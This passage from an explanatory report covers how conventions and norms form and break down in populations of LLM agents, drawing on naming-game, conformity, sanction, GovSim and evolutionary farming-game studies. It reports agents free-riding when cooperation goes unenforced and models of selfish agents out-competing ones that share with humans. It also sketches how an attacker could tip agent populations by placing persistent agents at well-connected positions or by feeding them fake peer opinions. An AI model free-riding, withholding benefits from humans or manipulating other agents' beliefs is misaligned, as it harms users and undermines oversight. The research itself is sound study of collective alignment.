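Once a population has agreed, nearly every agent's record is full of successful matches, so no agent has a reason to change. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firm such agreements are by adding a committed minority of agents that always choose the other name. An ordinary agent loses points each time it meets one of them. If there are enough committed agents, the ordinary agent's record fills with failures and it switches, which then causes failures for others. Below that critical number, the population remains mixed.

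The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each convention. The "stronger" name is the one populations tended to choose when they started without a convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn the stronger name | To overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
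| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name with no outside pressure. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions and the researchers ran each test only three times. Even so, the models clearly differ widely. Damon Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that about 25% of a human group could overturn a convention, and Flint Ashery and colleagues describe their own results as qualitatively similar. But the share needed ranged from 0 to 67% across models, so the human figure is a poor guide to any particular model.

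Bin Tareaf also found that the critical share varies between models. He could estimate it for seven models, and no estimate fell within the range he gives for humans, 21–25%. Two models tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%. Two other models did not tip even at 40%.

These experiments let any agent meet any other. In practice, an assistant may deal with a few regular partners while a marketplace deals with thousands. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored probabilities from four models to simulate populations on fixed networks. In the most uneven network, about half of the 10,000 agents had only four or five partners, while the best-connected 2.5% had about 55 on average. The median share of committed agents that could overturn a convention depended heavily on where they were:

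| Position of the committed agents | Median critical share |
|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% |
| Random agents | 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% |

An attacker would only need to put persistent agents in well-connected positions, without hacking any agent or sending it a hidden instruction. The obvious defence is to watch those positions most closely, which requires knowing which agents deal with each other.

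Tests in which any agent can meet any other can also make a convention look safer than it is. For Phi-4, the median share of randomly placed agents needed to overturn the stronger word was 29% in such tests, but 13% when each agent had four fixed partners. The share also fell for GPT-4o, from 17% to 12%, but rose for Llama 3.1, from 24% to 31%, so developers would have to test their own model on their own network.

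The network can change which convention a population adopts. Large populations of GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when everyone could meet. When each agent had only four fixed partners, populations of 100,000 of the same agents always settled on "he".

Other populations never reach a single convention. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiments, 16 agents each had three fixed partners and ten letters to choose from. Networks made up of close-knit clusters kept more competing letters than evenly connected networks did. Agents inside a cluster matched well with their neighbours, while those that linked two clusters did worse. A longer memory helped the clustered networks settle sooner, but on more than one letter. If a population needs one rule everywhere, as drivers do on a shared road, agreement among neighbours may not be enough.

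### A hundred disagreements

It makes no difference to people which letter wins the naming game. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* examines whether agents that individually lean towards one option can settle on the opposite one as a group. De Marzo, Bellina and their colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs were political, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels, and a few were trivial, such as cats versus dogs.

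Each population had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step the program picked one agent, showed it a list of the other 49 with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents earned no points and were not told to agree. They had no memory of earlier steps, including their own last answers.

The agents followed the majority anyway. Let *m* be the majority's lead, meaning the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. It runs from −1 to 1. For nearly every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

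P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how sharply an agent responds to the majority. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and picks at random. The number *h* is the agent's own leaning, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. A leaning of 0.1 has the same effect as an extra lead of 0.1 for the first opinion.

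Suppose β = 2 and *h* = 0.1. If the other agents are evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If they all hold the second opinion, it chooses the first less than 3% of the time.

### When a bad majority can last

Physicists know this formula from the study of magnets, where each atom tends to point the same way as the others and an outside field favours one direction. The formula gives an exact value for the strongest leaning that conformity can overcome.

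If every agent chooses the first opinion with probability P(*m*), the average lead will be P(*m*) − [1 − P(*m*)], which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The population is in balance when this is the same as the lead it already has:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Plotted against *m*, the left side is a straight line with slope 1 and the right side is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the line and the curve cross only once, and the population always returns to the opinion it leans towards. If β is greater than 1, they can cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable majorities, one for each opinion, and the middle crossing is the tipping point between them.

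Now suppose the agents lean towards the first opinion, so *h* is positive and the bad majority is the crossing where *m* is most negative. A stronger leaning shifts the curve to the left. The bad majority and the tipping point move towards each other, meet and disappear. When they meet, the curve just touches the line, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]), which at a crossing equals β(1 − *m*²). Setting this equal to 1 gives *m* = −*s*, where

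*s* = √(1 − 1/β).

Putting *m* = −*s* back into the balance equation gives −artanh(*s*) = β(*h* − *s*), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The critical leaning is therefore

h_c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/β.

For β = 2, *s* is about 0.71 and artanh(*s*) is about 0.88, so h_c is about 0.27. A population with a leaning of 0.3 therefore always recovers, but one with a leaning of 0.1 can become trapped, with about 48 of its 50 agents supporting the opinion they lean against. Its tipping point is a lead of about −0.2, so it tends to become trapped once more than about 30 agents hold that opinion.

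The limit rises quickly with conformity. The last column below translates it into the behaviour of one agent facing an evenly split group.

| Conformity β | Largest leaning that can be trapped | How often an agent at this limit picks its favoured opinion when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

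Training agents to hold firmer views would therefore protect a population with moderate conformity. If conformity is strong, even agents that almost always give the favoured answer when the group is evenly split can settle on the other answer. Making agents less conformist would then help more than making their views firmer.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and *h* for each model and pair. The proportion of pairs in the region where a bad majority can last was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini with its reasoning set to the minimum). To test the limit, they took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten populations per pair with 95% of the agents on the wrong side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the bad majority lasted from those where it didn't.

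One pair in the trapped region for Gemma 3 27B was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, they always settled on the first. When 35 of the 50 started with the second, some populations settled on the first and others on the second. When 45 did, almost all populations stayed with the second. The same model's leaning toward renewable energy over fossil fuels was strong enough that its populations returned to renewable energy from every starting point.

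Strictly speaking, the formula describes an infinitely large population. In a finite population, enough agents will eventually change their minds at random to escape the trap, but the expected wait grows very quickly with the number of agents.

### Why the population stays tipped

Stubborn agents can trap a population in a bad convention. In the gender example, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn ones were removed. On energy, 225 stubborn agents also shifted the population's opinion, but it reverted after they left.

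The agents in the gender example could not remember the stubborn agents, but kept the new opinion because each one, when asked again, saw a list in which nearly everyone held it. Its answer was then added to the list that the next agent saw. The population's current opinions serve as its memory, and they don't show that outsiders caused the change.

The same theory gives the number of stubborn agents needed to permanently tip a population. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, it is about 0.28 per ordinary agent, so 15 are enough to tip a population of 50. In some of the real cases, less than 10% was enough. Attackers may need even fewer, because an agent responds to the opinions it sees. A few agents that post constantly can look like many, and someone who controls what an agent reads could show it opinions from peers that don't exist.

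The theory also suggests that defenders could move the population back by adding a few stubborn agents that always support the better opinion, then removing them once the others have recovered. In the same example, this takes only about 0.11 stubborn agents for each ordinary one, or six for a population of 50, because the ordinary agents' own leaning now favors the change. Defenders would first have to notice that the population had tipped, which would be hard if they tested agents one at a time, since an agent that sees no peers may give the right answer.

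### From opinions to actions

A bad opinion in this experiment is one that goes against the agents' own leaning, and it need not harm people. Reasonable people disagree on many of the pairs, and the choice between cats and dogs is harmless either way. If the agents leaned toward a harmful opinion, conformity could equally keep them on a better one. The leaning also comes from answers given in front of a group, so it may differ from what the same model would say alone.

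The agents only stated opinions, which had no consequences, and the prompt contained little except a list of what others thought. An agent that runs a power grid would have data on costs and emissions and would see the effects of its choices, so it might follow its peers much less. But in Shehata and Li's experiment, simulated peers also swayed some models on factual problems.

It is hard to say whether memory would help. An agent that remembered its earlier answer might stick to it, which would slow both the shift to a bad majority and the recovery from it. The naming-game agents had memories, and committed minorities still overturned their conventions.

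The agents also saw every other agent's opinion. If each saw only a few neighbours, the better opinion might survive in some parts of the network, as several letters did in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's clusters. A few well-connected agents might also mislead many others at once, as happened in Passaro and colleagues' simulations.

All the models in the naming-game and opinion experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and greater ability may not solve the problem. When De Marzo and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same family, the larger ones tended to conform more, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. One explanation is that larger models read better and so respond more to what the list of peers implies. Larger groups also seemed slightly more vulnerable. As populations grew from 20 to 500, conformity held steady or rose,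 while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken.

However, the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting where they could. A model that thought before answering might notice that 49 identical opinions from copies of itself provide little more evidence than one. Five wordings of the prompt produced the same S-shaped response, but some changed β and *h* enough to move a pair into or out of the trapped region. To know whether a population is safe, a developer would have to measure both numbers with the prompts its agents will actually receive.

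## What makes agents keep a rule when breaking it pays?

An agent that follows a convention is doing what is best for itself, because the others follow it too. But if the ten assistants that share a computing service agree never to flood it, each can still gain 0.8 for its own user by breaking the agreement, whatever the other nine do. The rule will last only if an agent that breaks it loses more than it gains.

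### How large a sanction must be

Suppose an agent that breaks the rule has a chance *q* of suffering a sanction of size *S*. On average it gains 0.8 and loses *qS*, so obeying pays only if

*qS* > 0.8.

A sanction that always follows a breach need only exceed 0.8. It must exceed 1.6 if it follows half the time, and 8 if it follows one time in ten.

Enforcers also punish some agents by mistake. If an agent that obeys has a chance *f* of suffering the sanction, agents do better by obeying only if (*q* − *f*)*S* is more than 0.8. When *q* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1, the sanction must be more than 2. If obedient agents are punished as often as offenders, no sanction is large enough.

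The gain from breaking the rule also grows with the number of users. With *n* users sharing the harm, an assistant that breaks the rule gains 1 − 2/*n*, which is 0.8 for ten users and 0.9 for twenty. A guaranteed sanction of 0.85 would deter an assistant in a population of ten users but not in one of twenty.

### Who pays to punish?

Someone has to impose the sanction, usually at a loss. Suppose an assistant can prevent one further breach by punishing an offender, but doing so reduces its own user's payoff by 0.3. The breach would have reduced the ten users' combined payoff by 2, but the punisher's user would have lost only 0.2. Punishing therefore leaves that user 0.1 worse off.

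Punishing breaches creates a second social dilemma, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, call a second-order dilemma. If one punishment prevented two breaches, it would save the punisher's user 0.4, enough to justify punishing. Even then, each assistant would do better if another one did the punishing.

People often punish rule-breakers even when they don't benefit from doing so. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) recounts that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that punishment by other players keeps people contributing in public goods games. AI agents may not share this habit. However, as the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) points out, the way people design AI agents determines which of them bear the burden of punishment. A designer can make agents punish even when the agents don't benefit,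 which is much harder to do with people.

### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the second-order dilemma with 20 agents. Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, which both range from 0 to 1. The game works like this:

1. An agent gets an opportunity to break a rule and learns the chance that each other agent will see it. This chance is a random number between 0 and 1.
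2. The agent breaks the rule if its boldness is greater than that chance. It then gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Each agent that sees the breach punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. This costs the punisher 2 points and the offender 9.
4. After every agent has had four opportunities, the most successful agents leave two copies each and the least successful leave none. Small random changes in the traits keep some variety.

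If the other agents always punished, an offender could lose up to 19 × 9 = 171 points for a gain of 3. Breaking the rule would then raise an agent's expected score only if each of the others had less than about a 2% chance of seeing it. But the punisher loses 2 points each time, while everyone shares the benefit. Less vengeful agents therefore score higher and leave more copies. Once few agents punish, bold agents do best and the norm collapses.

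Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents could also punish any agent that saw a breach and let it pass. This again lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. An agent's vengefulness also determined how often it did this. The norm became established in all five runs.

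This gives agents a reason to punish, because an agent that saves 2 points by not punishing risks losing far more. However, when Galan and Izquierdo repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the norm almost always held after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

The norm's success undermines it. When agents are very timid, they break the rule only when hardly anyone is likely to see. An agent that sees a breach and ignores it is then just as unlikely to be seen, so it can safely avoid the loss it would take by punishing. Vengefulness declines, which makes ignoring a breach even safer, and eventually agents benefit from being bold again.

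Galan and Izquierdo found that a norm is more secure when agents gain more from breaking it. When they raised that gain from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. Agents broke the norm slightly more often, so those that failed to punish violations had more chances to get caught.

The original result also depended on extreme penalties. In one round, an agent could gain 3 points from a breach but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo reduced the points that both punisher and punished lost in these second-order punishments to a tenth, the norm soon collapsed. They suggest smaller penalties are more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about it.

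Researchers disagree about whether the same trait must govern both punishing rule-breakers and punishing those who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo expect the norm to fail if separate traits govern them, because agents could then obey the rule without taking on the burden of enforcing it. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, broadly supported Axelrod's results and found that the two kinds of punishment need not be linked. Metanorms also exist among people and vary widely between societies, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* takes as a sign that people learn them.

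### Planting agents that always punish

A designer who controls only some of the agents can program them to punish those that break a rule. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) describes an imaginary warehouse where robots from several designers borrow tools and must put them back. A new designer, under pressure to improve performance, builds a robot that saves time by leaving its tools anywhere. The warehouse's own designer responds by programming some robots to punish offenders, and tells everyone that nobody can switch this behaviour off.

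In their numerical example, agents meet in random pairs. Two agents that obey the rule get 2 each. A cheat that meets an obedient agent gets 10, and its victim loses 10. A punisher stops cooperating once it knows that an agent has cheated, so a cheat that meets a punisher loses 5.

Let *x* be the share of punishers among the agents a cheat may meet, and suppose the rest simply obey. The cheat's average payoff is

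10(1 − *x*) − 5*x* = 10 − 15*x*.

The cheat gets less than the 2 it would get by obeying only if *x* is more than 8/15, or about 53%. Punishers must therefore outnumber the agents that merely obey. A small minority of punishers is enough only if the penalty is much heavier. If the cheat lost 70 instead of 5 when it met a punisher, punishers would need to make up just over 10% of the agents.

The choice of rule also affects how many punishers are needed. In a second version of the game, two obedient agents get 0 each, and the other payoffs are the same. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the population to enforce a rule against cheating. Another rule would assign one agent in each pair, at random with equal odds, to take 10 and the other to give up 10. The average payoff is still 0, but punishers need to make up only a third of the population,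 because the agent that takes 10 has no reason to break the rule and the other would cut its loss only from 10 to 5.

If the threat works, nobody cheats and the punishers never have to carry it out. This avoids the second-order dilemma, because the punishers do not choose whether to punish and rarely lose anything by it. But the cheats must know about the threat and work out that they no longer gain by cheating, and the punishers must learn who has cheated. If there are many owners, it is also unlikely that any one of them controls half the agents. The marketplace operator could impose heavier penalties, but this is closer to an outside institution than to agents enforcing a norm among themselves.

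### Learning from punishment

The agents in Axelrod's model and in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model start with the rule and the penalty. Around 2020, researchers at DeepMind and several universities studied agents that have to discover both. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) puts eight agents at a time in a small world with berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. Agents can fire a beam at one another, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

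Agents that had no rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. In a second version, an agent that ate the berry appeared in a different colour to the others, and any agent that hit the offender with a beam received 35 points. Agents first learned to punish offenders, and only then learned to avoid the berry.

In a third version, eating one particular harmless berry also marked an agent for punishment. This pointless taboo helped the agents avoid the poisonous berry and gave them more offenders to practise punishing early in training. Their punishment also stayed more accurate, whereas some populations with only the useful taboo slipped back into punishing innocent agents. But the pointless taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, because punishing harmless acts is wasteful. Köster and colleagues again argued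 that such rules can help a group enforce the rules that matter when they published the work as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

The experiment does not address the second-order dilemma, because a successful punisher gains 35 − 20 = 15 points. The agents also did not choose the taboos, which were part of the game.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) removes both of these conditions. The agents share a record of every opportunity one agent had to punish another, and whether it did. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then gets an internal reward for punishing what the group would punish, and a larger internal penalty for punishing anything else. The designer thus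 gives each agent a motive to enforce whatever norms the group settles on.

In one of the two test games, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more common it is, so everyone gains if all the agents plant one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. Groups with the classifier came closer to a single colour and earned more, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished at least as much as ordinary learning agents but more consistently, so agents could learn what to avoid.

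Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did worse than agents with the shared record, but better than agents with no classifier. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifier from learning after a certain point, because when it kept learning, the group's earnings rose and then fell. This is possibly because once agents stop doing something, the record no longer contains examples of anyone being punished for it, and the classifier stops labelling it as wrong. That would resemble how Axelrod's metanorm fails, since in both cases enforcement weakens when breaches are rare. A designer might therefore stage occasional breaches to check that agents still respond.

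### "What if everybody did that?"

LLMs are trained on text full of quotas, fines and quarrels over shared land, so agents built on them start with some knowledge of how people share resources. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues drew on this in 2024 with GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules for the lake as follows. The lake starts with 100 units of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to a maximum of 100. If fewer than 5 units remain, the lake collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months, and the agents talk between catches.

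Five agents can take 10 units each forever, since the 50 that remain grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, the lake has 80 units the next month, 40 the month after, and then nothing. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study kept the resource from running out. Most failed because they did not work out the long-term effects of their catches.

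Piatti and colleagues also tested a hint based on universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?" Before choosing, each agent given the hint read a line in its instructions stating what would happen to the resource if every agent took the same amount. Groups that received the hint managed the resource significantly better.

Universalisation would also solve the ten assistants' dilemma without sanctions. Every user is better off if nobody floods the service than if everybody does, so an assistant that chose by this test would hold back. But if the other nine assistants don't use the test and flood the service, the one that holds back leaves its user with the worst result.

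The test also fails when agents need to do different things. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, all nine agents chose the larger of two servers when they should have split up between them. Universalisation would have led to the same mistake, because more jobs finish if everybody chooses the larger server than if everybody chooses the smaller one.

### Would current models punish?

GovSim's agents could talk but could not punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven LLM agents punish or reward one another in a 15-round public goods game. In each round, an agent first chose to join a group with sanctions or a group without them. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, a member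 could then spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

If all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens therefore ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. Six punishment tokens, one from each of the other agents, would take away 18, making this unprofitable.

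The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same design. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0 by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
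| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did, but they almost never punished and gave rewards instead. Rewards can also make contributing worthwhile, but agents must keep giving them in every round, while a threat of punishment doesn't have to be carried out if everybody obeys. Llama's cooperation may not have depended on rewards or punishment. It is unclear whether a group that punishes so rarely could control a determined free rider.

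The models that contributed least were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because the group it had joined had no way to enforce cooperation. But these are early reasoning models, and the tests date from early 2025.

More recent work casts doubt on whether LLM agents adjust to events in a game as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared agents built on Qwen 2.5 models with people in a four-player game with 20 tokens per round. People contributed less as the rounds went on, while the agents' contributions stayed level or rose. The agents did not hold back even in a round they knew was the last. Teo attributes this to the agents recognising the type of game, choosing a level of cooperation that fits it, and keeping to that level.

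If that is right, the condition *qS* > 0.8 may have little relevance to such agents. If an agent keeps to one level of cooperation whatever happens, neither temptation nor sanctions will change its behaviour during the game. But Qwen 2.5 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and more capable agents may respond more to their payoffs.

### When agents write the penalties

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5, in a version of GovSim where agents make their own laws. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, which may limit catches, fine offenders, move fish between accounts or expel a member. The agents see a preview of its effects and vote. If a majority approves, the program runs automatically in every later round. Once a law has passed,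 no agent has to give up its own resources to punish anyone, so the second-order dilemma disappears.

Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. When the lake could easily provide this, all five survived all 12 rounds in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% of runs without them. With 40 runs of each kind and several such comparisons in the study, this difference could be due to chance.

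In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Laws then made almost no difference. Groups avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them. The agents did propose laws that would leave fewer agents to feed. Across all versions, laws that visibly expelled a named member made up 17% of proposals, but fewer than 2% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

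Rehm then asked agents to vote on one fixed law that expelled a member. The law won 8% approval when the preview named the member to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not remove the difference. In another test, adding one sentence to the instructions raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

Expulsion in this experiment saves food, and the expelled agent need not have broken any rule, so the result is indirect evidence about punishment. But it does show that automatic enforcement makes the difficulty come earlier, when agents must agree to a penalty that might fall on them. Whoever writes the preview strongly influences whether they agree.

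Two changes raised the survival rate in the harshest version to 27.5%. One let the agents reason at length, and all of these successes involved expelling someone. The other gave the group a reserve of 100 units, which agents almost always shared out instead of expelling anyone. Reasoning helped here, although it was associated with free riding in the public goods game that Piedrahita and colleagues used. A likely explanation is that an agent that thinks ahead can see that an empty lake will starve it too, whereas in the public goods game it can see that free riding pays. Better reasoning would then correct agents' mistakes about their own interests but not resolve the conflict between those interests and the group's.

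### Rules that help nobody

An agent obeys a rule when the sanction it expects for breaking the rule outweighs the gain, whether or not the rule helps anyone else. Suppose the ten assistants require one another to attach a useless form to every request, which lowers the sender's payoff by 0.5. A sanction of 1, applied every time, would enforce this rule as well as it would the ban on flooding the service. With a metanorm, even an assistant that recognised the form as useless would have to punish others for leaving it out.

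Biologists and anthropologists have long known that punishment can sustain other behaviors as well as cooperation. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called their 1992 paper "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". The Centre for Human Progress notes that the same kinds of sanctions that support cooperation also uphold clothing customs, food taboos and some harmful practices.

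This also happened to the agents that learned from a shared record. In the berry game, some groups settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite colour. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those that planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify blue as approved, and the group went on enforcing it. Every agent gets 1 from a blue berry. If all the berries were red, or all were green, half the agents would get 2 from each berry and the others 1, an average of 1.5. Groups that settled on blue therefore got a third less from each berry than they could have, but Vinitsky and colleagues found that the blue norm remained fairly stable.

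Supporters of norm learning can reply that some pointless rules are useful. They can cite the berry experiment by Köster and colleagues and *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the latter's simulations, groups with many "silly rules" that were easy to follow were less likely to collapse when their members wrongly came to doubt that others would punish violations. Silly rules gave members more chances to see that enforcement still worked. This is a good argument for tolerating rules that are easy to follow, but not for tolerating harmful ones, which the same enforcement would make just as durable.

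One way people can influence which rules the agents enforce is through the shared record. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that humans could add their disapproval to it, as drivers already do when they honk at a self-driving car. The agents would then learn to punish what people object to, as well as what other agents do. However, the classifier learns from all the punishments in the record. If agents deal with one another thousands of times for every time a person steps in, the agents' judgments will largely determine what it learns, unless the designer gives human disapproval much more weight.

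## Do shared rules survive when agents copy, change and compete?

Sanctions deter agents that can anticipate them, but some agents may follow the instructions in their prompts whatever the consequences. A rule can still disappear among such agents without any of them changing its behavior, because people keep and copy the agents that do well and replace the rest.

Natural selection occurs when agents differ, their copies inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many copies each agent leaves. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents could adapt much faster than living things, because developers can rewrite and recombine their software almost at will and the agents can pass on vast amounts of information. The danger for collective-scale alignment is that an agent that uses resources to help people has less left for growth.

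### The farming game

The economist Sylvain Chassang designed a farming game to study this danger. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. An AI agent runs each farm according to a constitution, which is a short list of written principles. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent plants its crop.
2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm, and the two agents read each other's constitutions. If both agree to trade, each farm gets beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
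3. Each agent decides how much of its beer to send to humans, and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Some farms die and new ones appear. A farm's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits its constitution.

Humans write the first constitutions and have no control after that. Agents can punish each other only by refusing to trade. The threat of this cannot make a selfish agent share, because each agent follows its constitution, but an actual refusal can stop the agent's farm from growing.

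In the simplest version, a successful trade gives each farm one unit of beer. A farm that sends a fraction *s* to humans invests the remaining 1 − *s*, while a selfish farm invests all of it. If *s* is 0.5 and nobody refuses to trade, each selfish farm wins twice as many new farms as each sharing one. If no farm lasted longer than a round, selfish farms would grow from 1% of the population to a majority in seven rounds.

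### Unravelling from the top

One defence is to add a second principle, "trade only with farms that share". Farms could then share but still trade with anyone, so a third principle might be "trade only with farms that hold the second principle". The third principle resembles Axelrod's metanorm, and more can be added in the same way without limit.

Chassang proves that no finite chain is evolutionarily stable. In the deterministic sense, a very large population is stable if it returns to its original state after a few mutants of any one kind enter it once.

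The proof starts with the last principle in the chain. Suppose all farms hold the three principles and a mutant drops the third. No farm checks whether its partners hold the third principle, because that would require a fourth principle. The mutant therefore keeps all its partners and may gain some that it would have refused before. It grows at least as fast as the others, so the population never returns to its original state. Once the third principle is gone, no farm checks for the second, so farms can safely drop that too. Then no farm checks for sharing, and a farm that stops sharing can invest more without losing any partners.

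Only the last step is sure to bring a gain. Dropping the third principle makes no difference to a farm's growth while every other farm still holds it, so the early steps happen by chance and could take a long time. The selfish population at the end is much more stable, because a mutant that shares invests less than its neighbours, and one that trades only with sharers finds no partners.

### A rule that covers itself

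The chain of principles holds if the last principle also covers itself. Chassang's "norm enforcers" share with humans and refuse to trade with any farm whose constitution lacks one of their principles, including this refusal to trade. Any farm that drops a principle therefore loses trading partners.

Suppose mutants make up a fraction ε of the population. A norm enforcer meets another enforcer with probability 1 − ε and keeps 1 − *s* of its beer, so it invests (1 − *s*)(1 − ε) on average. A mutant can trade only with other mutants, so it invests at most ε. The enforcers are certain to grow faster as long as

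ε < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

| Share of beer sent to humans | Share of mutants that enforcers can outgrow |
|---|---|
| 10% | up to 47% |
| 50% | up to 33% |
| 90% | up to 9% |

Norm enforcers are therefore evolutionarily stable, but the more they give to humans, the smaller the invasion needed to overturn them.

### When mutations never stop

Deterministic stability accounts for only one disturbance. In a finite population whose constitutions keep changing, selfish farms can keep appearing and, by luck, win enough new farms to pass the tipping point. Stochastic stability is the test for this case. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as mutations become rarer but never stop.

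Suppose there are *N* farms, each either a norm enforcer or selfish, and one farm dies at a time. If mutations are very rare, the farms are nearly always all of one type. Occasionally a single mutant appears, and its descendants either die out or take over. The long-run result depends only on which type is more likely to take over from the other.

Both takeovers pass through the same mixed states, in opposite directions. When *k* farms are selfish, the chance that the population loses a selfish farm, divided by the chance that it gains one, is

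(1 − *s*)(*N* − *k*)/*k*.

The fraction (*N* − *k*)/*k* appears because the more common type finds partners more easily. The factor 1 − *s* appears because enforcers give away beer. To compare the two takeovers, we multiply this ratio over all the mixed states, from *k* = 1 to *k* = *N* − 1. The fractions cancel in pairs, since being common helps both types equally, but each state leaves a factor of 1 − *s*. An enforcer is therefore only (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) times as likely to take over as a selfish farm, and the share of time that the enforcers hold the population is

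(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1)].

With ten farms and *s* = 0.5, a selfish mutant takes over from enforcers about once in 38 attempts, while an enforcer takes over from selfish farms once in 19,683. The enforcers' long-run share is about 0.2% and approaches zero as the number of farms grows.

Even this assumes that each type is equally likely to mutate into the other. Chassang thinks the assumption is probably optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

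However, the formula does not show how soon selfish farms will replace the enforcers. With 100 farms, a lone selfish mutant has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of taking over, so a large population of enforcers could last a very long time if mutations were rare. The danger is greater when mutations are frequent enough for many selfish farms to appear at once.

### Enforcers that relax when outnumbered

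Norm enforcers go on giving away beer and refusing partners even when they are in the minority and can least afford it. Chassang's "pragmatic enforcers" adjust to their own share of the population. In one of his numerical examples, they follow these rules:

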